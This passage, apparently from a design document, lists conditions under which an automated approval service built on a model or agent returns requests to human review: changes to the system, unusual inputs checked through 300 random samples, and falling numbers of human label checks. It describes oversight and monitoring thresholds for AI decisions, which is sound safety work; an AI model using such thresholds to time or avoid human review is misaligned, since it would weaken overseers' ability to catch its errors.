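- **Somebody changes the model, the rules, the agent or its tools.** The affected requests start again at the first stage, even if no alarm has gone off, because labels from before the change may no longer apply.
- **The inputs look unusual.** Reviewers check 300 random approvals from the unusual group. If they find no misses, the group's miss rate is probably below 1%, and the operator can treat these inputs as normal from then on. The fixed number of checks prevents a harmless shift from returning the whole service to human review, as it would have done in Cao's DC experiment.
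- **Labels stop arriving.** If people complete fewer than 20,000 random checks in 30 days, the service sends more requests to people or delays those that can wait until the checks catch up.
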